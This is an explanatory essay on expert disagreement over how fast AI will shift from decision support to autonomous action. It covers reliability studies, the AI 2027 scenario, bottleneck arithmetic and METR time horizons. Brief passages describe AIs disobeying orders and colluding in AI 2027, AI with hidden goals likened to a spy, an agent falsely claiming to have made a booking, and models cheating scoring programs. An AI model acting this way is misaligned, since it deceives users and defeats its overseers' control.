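# How fast will AI move from advising people to acting on its own? The expert disagreement and its evidence

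## What the experts disagree about

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in commercial use has supplied people with information, such as a credit score, a ranking of search results or a suggested diagnosis. AI companies now also sell agents, which are programs built around a language model that can take actions such as browsing the web, running code or changing records in a database. Experts disagree about how quickly AI will go from helping people decide to acting without them in hacking, ordinary business, war and diplomacy. Some expect gradual change over decades, as happened with electricity. Others expect progress to accelerate rapidly because they think AI will help build better AI. The two groups often read the same studies. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use words like "autonomous" and "fast" to mean different things.

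### From advice to autonomy

Suppose an airline customer writes to ask for a refund. Under decision support, AI reads the message, checks the fare rules and tells a clerk that the airline seems to owe $240. The clerk decides and makes the payment. With a human in the loop, AI prepares the payment, but no money moves until the clerk approves it. With a human on the loop, AI pays the customer by itself while the clerk watches the refunds and can stop them. In autonomous operation, AI handles the whole case and nobody approves or supervises the steps, though a manager might look at the totals at the end of the month.

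Engineers have long used ladders like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, with "human-out-of-the-loop" at the top. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, so the clerk might see only refunds above $1,000. The observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

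The more useful argument in Feng and colleagues' essay is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the system can do. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple calculating program run unattended all night. So a test of ability cannot show which level of autonomy an airline or an army will choose. The official level also doesn't settle how much control people really have. A clerk who approves four hundred refunds a day may stop reading them, and Feng and colleagues treat this "rubber stamping" as an open problem. They propose measuring autonomy directly by running the agent alone, then gradually adding human help until it passes a set score, and recording how much help that took.

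### Capability, reliability and diffusion

AI capability, reliability and diffusion can grow at different speeds. Capability is what a system can do at its best under test conditions. A well-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Reliability is how often the system does a task correctly, including in rare and difficult cases. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into everyday use by firms, governments and households.

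*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a serious attempt to measure the gap between capability and reliability. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which call for web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

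Their measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its results are consistent. One that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They average this with other measures of consistency, and with scores for robustness and well-judged confidence, to get an overall reliability figure that is meant to be separate from accuracy.

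On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80% for the most accurate, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The team calls the reliability gains small, though that depends somewhat on how they are measured. The gap to a perfect score shrank by more than half for reliability and by about three quarters for accuracy. The components of reliability are more informative. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents, the confidence score rose from 0.43 to 0.84, but consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82. On the general assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study covers only two sets of tasks and no models later than mid-2026, so it is better evidence that reliability lags accuracy than of how long the lag will last.

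The lag matters more with each increase in autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If an airline used such an agent for 10,000 refund requests a day, the agent would get 1,000 wrong. Under decision support, clerks would catch many of those errors, but in autonomous operation every one would reach a customer. For comparison, aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

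The spread of AI takes longer to observe, and there are historical precedents for both sides. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. By contrast, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The two figures do not really conflict, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power.

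### Three archetypes and two views

The RAND review is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It sorts expert opinion into three archetypes:

- Scaling maximalists think that today's methods, with more computing power and some help from AI in research, will produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
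- Paradigm shift advocates think that current deep learning is a sound foundation but that AGI needs new ideas as well. Those who expect modest changes to be enough put it in the mid-2030s to 2040s. Those who see fundamental limits put it in the 2050s or later.
- Economic skeptics mostly leave the date of AGI open. They doubt that it would change the economy quickly, and expect transformation in the 2040s or later.

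The economic skeptics are answering a separate question, so a person can consistently expect AI capabilities to advance quickly and the economy to change slowly. If AGI arrived in 2030, firms would still have to reorganise work, settle who is liable for mistakes, obtain permits, and build robots for anything physical. They might also face opposition from workers and the public. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. They also describe a more worrying combination, in which capabilities advance rapidly inside AI laboratories while the economy barely changes, so outsiders see little of the progress.

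The archetypes summarize opinions and are not themselves evidence. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The disagreement about the move from advice to action is simpler to describe as two positions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the reliability study, set out the gradual view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because adoption, reliability and institutions set the pace. On this view, AI may keep improving quickly, but organisations will hand over decisions one kind at a time, after experience has shown where the systems fail. People will keep control of many decisions and take on new work directing and checking AI.

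Experts who hold the rapid view expect AI to soon do most cognitive work without people. They think progress will speed up once AI automates AI research, because each generation of systems will do more of the research that produces the next, and do it faster. They also expect very capable systems to help firms and governments adopt them, and competition to push those that hesitate. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the most detailed public statement of this view.

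### A dispute about history?

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University's government department argue that the two camps differ mostly over how to read the history of technology, and less over AI than it seems. They call the camps transformationalists and skeptics, and split each into a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists hold that radical change is inevitable, while weak ones hold that it is probable. Weak skeptics dispute the forecasts, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over the long term.

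They trace these positions to three questions that they think science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and anyone could recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. They describe three scenarios for the last question. In stagnation, obstacles multiply faster than the innovations that overcome them. In a steady state, the two keep pace. In a singularity, each innovation makes the next one easier.

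In one long-running argument, the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that individual technologies level off but are replaced by faster-growing ones, so overall progress stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis answers that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. While growth is still rising, the choice between the curves depends largely on prior belief, and the cautious choice can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

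If Fisher and Severini are right, a new benchmark record should change few minds, because each side can already explain it. Evidence about the pattern of change, such as whether research is getting cheaper or more expensive and how long firms take to reorganise, would deserve more weight. Technical experts would deserve less deference on the economy and society, where Fisher and Severini want to hear more from historians, philosophers and political theorists. The comparison with electricity would also be somewhat weaker, since choosing electricity as the precedent already assumes much of the answer.

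The thesis works better for the distant future than for the next twenty years. If a machine issues an airline's refunds correctly, it makes no difference to the airline whether the machine is truly intelligent. Whether one thinks in decades or in cosmic history matters little to a forecast for 2035. Measurement can partly answer the third question, and Sarma and colleagues list observations that should change people's views, such as the share of AI research that AI carries out and how deeply firms build AI into their work. But they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, as one would expect if prior beliefs about history strongly influenced them.

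Fisher and Severini also say the transformationalists have more to prove, because they must be right on all three questions. This is fair against someone who calls a singularity certain, but the rapid view requires only some more years of fast progress and AI that can do AI research.

### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is a part of a process that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the basic argument in 1967, for programs in which only some of the work benefits from extra processors. His law is:

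overall speed-up = 1/((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If the whole job used to take one hour, the part that doesn't get faster still takes 1 − a hours, and the rest now takes a/s hours. The formula divides the old time by the new time.

Suppose half of the work on a refund is reading and checking, which AI can do, and half is dealing with the customer's bank, which it cannot. Then a = 0.5. As AI gets faster, a/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/0.5, so the whole job goes at most 2 times faster. If AI can speed up nine tenths of the work, the limit is 1/0.1, or 10 times.

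| Share of work sped up (a) | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast, more speed adds almost nothing, and large gains have to come from extending it to the remaining tasks. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this reasoning to science, where experiments can only run so fast, telescopes cost billions and aircraft need safety certificates.

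Critics of the rapid view use the same arithmetic, as in the forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. One of the scenario's writers replied there that its analysis already accounts for such bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty. In another online exchange, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a commenter supposed that AI gave little help with activities making up just 1% of AI research, so progress could become at most 100 times faster. The counter-argument is that an AI no better than a person at those activities may still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

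The formula also assumes that no amount of fast work can replace slow work, though a laboratory that can run a million cheap simulations may need fewer physical experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for such substitution by adding a third quantity, the strength of the bottlenecks. When bottlenecks are as strong as possible, his equation reduces to Amdahl's, with limits of 2 and 10. At a more moderate setting (θ = −1, where 0 would mean much easier substitution), the limits for the same two shares rise to 4 and 100.

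The share a also changes over time. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that essentially all growth in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with their machines improving at the historical rate. The estimate is preliminary and relies on asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks each industry had automated. Still, it suggests that past growth depended on moving work from the slow part of the formula to the fast part. The two views differ over how quickly AI can do that with the work that remains.

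## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks later. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the two as a pair. The two groups have debated each other in public, and later in 2025 they wrote an essay together about their shared expectations for the next few years, some of which have already proved wrong.

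### The argument for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's central premise is that invention, application and diffusion are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path into four steps: a new capability, products built on it, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by whole organisations. For the airline, the capability is a language model that understands refund requests, and a better model speeds up only this first step. The product is software that connects the model to the booking system. Clerks then have to learn when to trust it, and the airline has to reorganise its refunds department and settle who pays for errors.

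Safety concerns slow the later steps most. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores and insurance pricing. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Caution is reasonable because tools that do well in testing can fail in use. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms.

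"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, measure the wrong thing. An AI might fix isolated software bugs better than any engineer and still be unable to do an engineer's job.

The next premise is that AI learns more slowly when its mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely put many more unproven cars on the road at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn from drug trials, economic policy or other experiments on people.

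Finally, they expect people to stay in control, through audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, so "normal" does not mean small. Their argument that AI will diffuse slowly applies mainly to the economy, and much less to hacking or war. They explicitly leave out military AI, and in a May 2026 essay they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

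### The chain of events in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI advances from clumsy agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and it is misaligned if it has goals its makers did not intend.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts with agents that write code. In early 2026 they make its research about 50% faster. By March 2027 a newer model codes better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Bottlenecks elsewhere limit the research speedup to about four times, so the company automates the rest of the research too. Each generation of AI does more to design the next, and superintelligence follows within months. Rivalry between the United States and China discourages both governments from stopping. In one of the two endings, the American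 and Chinese AIs have orders to defend against each other, but they disobey and make a deal. In the other, people slow development in time, and humanity survives with the help of a mediocre system for controlling the AIs.

AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) which parts of the scenario to take seriously. He said the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on dates, misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable, such as the AIs' exact goals.

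The scenario in AI 2027 depends heavily on AI companies being able to adopt their own products without waiting for anyone else. Agents transform research at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, long before an airline trusts an agent to handle refunds.

### The dispute over adoption

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered Narayanan and Kapoor's theses one at a time in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It objects that they studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs committees, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

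In the newsletter they renamed after their essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that deployment differs from diffusion, because hundreds of millions of people can get a new capability overnight and hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

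The two sides also disagree about how to measure AI's importance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

Both sides have a point, but nearly all of this evidence concerns decision support. The doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks for red flags still chooses the treatment. Even if 76% is the right figure, it shows that professionals will take advice from AI quickly, but it is little evidence of when they will let AI act without them.

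The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument when it says that only three adopters matter much in its scenario: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models internally, so they avoid most of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital. An outside critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that slow early effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects might speed up later.

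### Can AI learn without decades of practice?

The AI Futures Project responds to the self-driving example by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so driving doesn't inherently take decades to learn. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does, but the group expects that to improve along with AI's other abilities. It similarly argues that a more efficient learner could gain a lot of social knowledge from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

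One reader, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, objected in the comments. To turn a motorcycle right, the rider briefly has to steer left. Beginners do this without being told, and usually don't believe afterwards that they did. The reader suspects that beginners reuse brain circuits that evolved for balance or running. If so, a teenager's twenty hours of practice build on abilities that took a very long time to evolve, which an AI can't easily copy.

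An AI system that has learned a skill also needs permission to use it. Societies let teenagers drive after a short test because they have a century of experience with how teenagers drive. A new AI system has no such record, however quickly it learned, and building one takes time on real roads. Better learning would therefore shorten the engineering part of those two decades much more than the part spent earning trust.

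Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a way around this limit. An AI that became extremely good at coding might pick up general skills, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes, that carry over to other work with little extra feedback. The mathematical results of 2026 are relevant to whether this could happen.

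### Self-improvement

The AI Futures Project regards recursive self-improvement as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and was surprised by how little they wrote about it. "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades, so more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment of takeoff.

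The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump. Its forecasts follow smooth curves, though these can still be very steep. The main disagreement is over how much faster research becomes as AI does more of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor later argued in AI as Normal Technology that even successful self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the technology. For example, an AI cannot get a drug approved by redesigning itself. The AI Futures Project thinks an AI could get a similar result in practice by helping to influence the officials who make the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

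The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance sets a limit in these areas and good human teams are already near it. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level, and notes that forecasters have improved a lot since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this improvement supports their view, because it came from people using better methods and tools, and people will use AI in the same way. Their prediction is one of the few in their essay that someone could test directly.

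### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to have the goals and values its makers intend. They borrow from computer security, where an organisation gives each program only the access it needs, watches for odd behaviour and builds defences where attacks would land. For example, a good filter is the best protection against fraudulent emails, because it is hard to build a writing tool that no fraudster can use.

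The AI Futures Project accepts this for AI of roughly human ability and says it could buy time. But it doubts that the methods would hold against much more capable AI. It compares the problem to espionage. The CIA has good computer security but still has to worry that some of its own staff are Russian spies. Access rules alone will not be enough against an AI that is cleverer than its supervisors and has different goals.

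They also disagree about how careful people will be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any system to prove itself on minor tasks long before anyone gives it important ones. The AI Futures Project points to the social network X, where an update in July 2025 led the built-in chatbot, Grok, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down before restoring it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that not every developer tests carefully, but weaker evidence about what a bank or an army would do, because the harm Grok could do was limited to writing offensive posts.

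### What the two sides agreed on

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a middle ground was hard to find, because the two positions rest on different ideas of how technology changes society. Yet they were already working on a joint statement. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Asterisk published the statement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed it as proponents of the rapid view.

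The two sides mainly agree on what to expect before strong AGI exists and what to expect if it is built soon. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans in virtually everything. Until it exists, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology: people whose tasks it automates will move to other tasks, AI will mostly be a tool, and industries will hand over work slowly. If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, they expect the result not to be normal at all.

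Neither side concedes much by agreeing to this. The bar for strong AGI is so high that the agreement mostly moves the dispute to when AI will reach it. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that the normal period might end somewhat earlier, especially if AI spends a long time at top-human level in many jobs but not all. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody will create strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because such a system would have to learn from the world as it operated.

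The more concrete expectations were these:

- AI might match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to be hard for AI.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 most people would still have jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

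The Paris example illustrates rare but absurd failures. A travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London. An AI might fail to navigate the website, book nothing and then claim that it had made the booking. *AI 2027* predicts that developers will fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Both sides agree that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.

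### The changing dates

*AI 2027* set its story in 2027 because that was about the most likely single year for strong AGI. When it came out, its authors' median dates were already later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. A forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before the median date as after it, so the median can be later than the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of later dates. By the time of the joint essay, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

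Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the AI 2027 team had moved its forecast later. Lifland and colleagues replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that the articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. They also published their past forecasts for AGI, which they defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

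| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Start of 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* focused on the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

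The AI Futures Project's latest timelines update, from August 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again. The group now relies most on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an automated coder. In the simple version of the group's model, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, and Kokotajlo estimates that it doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder at around May 2028.

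The starting value is the least certain input. In surveys, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own speed-up at 4 times. A study by the research organisation METR found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR believed this was too low because of who took part. Putting METR's figures in the same formula moves the date to between spring 2029 and spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months would also push it to early 2030. The forecast therefore holds up despite quite large errors in its inputs, as long as growth is exponential, which a supporter of the gradual view would dispute.

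According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August post, Kokotajlo's published forecast now has a median of November 2028 for AI at the level of top experts, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him that month, report a median of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research. His forecast is therefore roughly back to where it was when *AI 2027* came out. The figures are not quite comparable, because the August forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down, while some earlier ones tried to allow for other delays.

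Kokotajlo's median date has shifted by two years in each direction, but it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since late 2020 and has not kept receding as the years passed. Lifland's has moved much more, mostly towards Kokotajlo's. Narayanan and Kapoor give no comparable dates. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They consider detailed scenarios for later decades useful only to people who already hold the other view. *AI 2027* is therefore much easier to check against events than *AI as Normal Technology*.

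The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario fairly favourably. It estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the speed in the story. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The Project thinks the early-2026 chapter, on coding, was accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, was mostly wrong. The scenario's biggest numerical error was about public opinion, as a survey showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI.

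### The joint essay and the events of 2026

The forecast about benchmarks runs to 2027 or 2028, but the one about science already looks doubtful. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, refutations of two more conjectures, one of them 153 years old, followed before the end of the month, and OpenAI announced ten further results on 1 August. AI has also reportedly solved the million-dollar problem about the equations of fluid motion. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared that result to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov.

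Whether AI found these results "independently" is less clear. Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the Jacobian problem, so people chose the question and AI found the answer. Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic says an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it made unexpected progress on a related problem, raising the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The three conjectures from July were all false, so this result also shows that AI can do more than find counterexamples.

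Mathew told Fortune that the Jacobian result can be checked, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. If science means understanding as well as true answers, people still have some of the work to do. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security, went further and judged AI to be nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The July and August results make that judgment hard to defend for solving problems that other people have posed, though it may still be true of deciding which problems are worth posing.

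On a fair reading, the joint expectation has failed in mathematics, more than two years early. It could still hold in sciences that depend on experiments. Both camps made the error, but it is more awkward for the gradual view, because *AI 2027* had only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics resembles chess more than driving, because a computer can check a proof quickly and a wrong attempt harms nobody. Rapid progress in mathematics fits their premise about feedback, but it doesn't show how many other kinds of work are similar. They also wrote in September 2025, in AI as Normal Technology, that no new breakthrough should make people doubt their thesis, since it concerns AI's effects and allows for rapid progress in capabilities. That position is consistent, but it means that almost no result from a laboratory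 could refute their thesis.

The AI Futures Project has not relied on the mathematics either. Its August forecasts use coding speed, company revenue and the length of task that AI can complete. But one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste" (judging which research is worth doing) on questions with checkable answers. If that holds more widely, choosing research problems may not remain a human job for long.

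Recent evidence has also undercut the joint essay's prediction that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim because the prompt was many thousands of lines long, Google did not define what counted as human help, and nobody had checked whether the agents had copied existing code. Even so, they concluded that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

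There is less evidence on everyday errands, and it points the other way. In the closest study, the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, the most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time. At that rate, one in five trips to Paris would go wrong. But the tests were harder than booking a single flight in some ways and easier in others, since no agent had to use a live airline website. Later models may well do better.

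AI can settle a famous conjecture and still be hard to trust with booking a flight, because failed attempts do less harm in mathematics. A mathematician can let an AI fail a thousand times and keep the one proof that passes the check, but someone buying a plane ticket needs the first attempt to work and may not discover a mistake until the airline has taken the money.

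## How long a task AI can finish on its own

Supporters of the rapid view cite METR's time horizon more than any other measurement. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR has put models from 2019 onwards on one scale, in units anyone can understand. In early 2023, the best AI could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and in late 2026 it could finish tasks that take about a working week. A few more years at that pace would bring it to tasks that take people years. But it is unclear how much of anyone's job resembles the tasks METR uses.

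### How METR measures it

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks METR gives AI and how it measures their length. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each one has been solved. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

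Each AI model then tries every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. METR also doesn't count a batch of short tasks as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

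METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a chance of 0.8.

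OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, first scored a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The curve through those two points has a steepness, k, of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 36% chance of finishing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI's reliability can vary widely from one task to the next. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

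### The trend and what it implies

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published the recalculated results in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row of the table comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
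| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI, has found a similar trend for hacking tasks. Using METR's data, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for the 80% horizon. Including Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model from spring 2026, shortens it to 4 months.

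In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

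To turn a doubling time into a date, count the doublings:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length/current length)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. That would take 31 months if each doubling takes 4.2 months, or 52 months if each takes seven.

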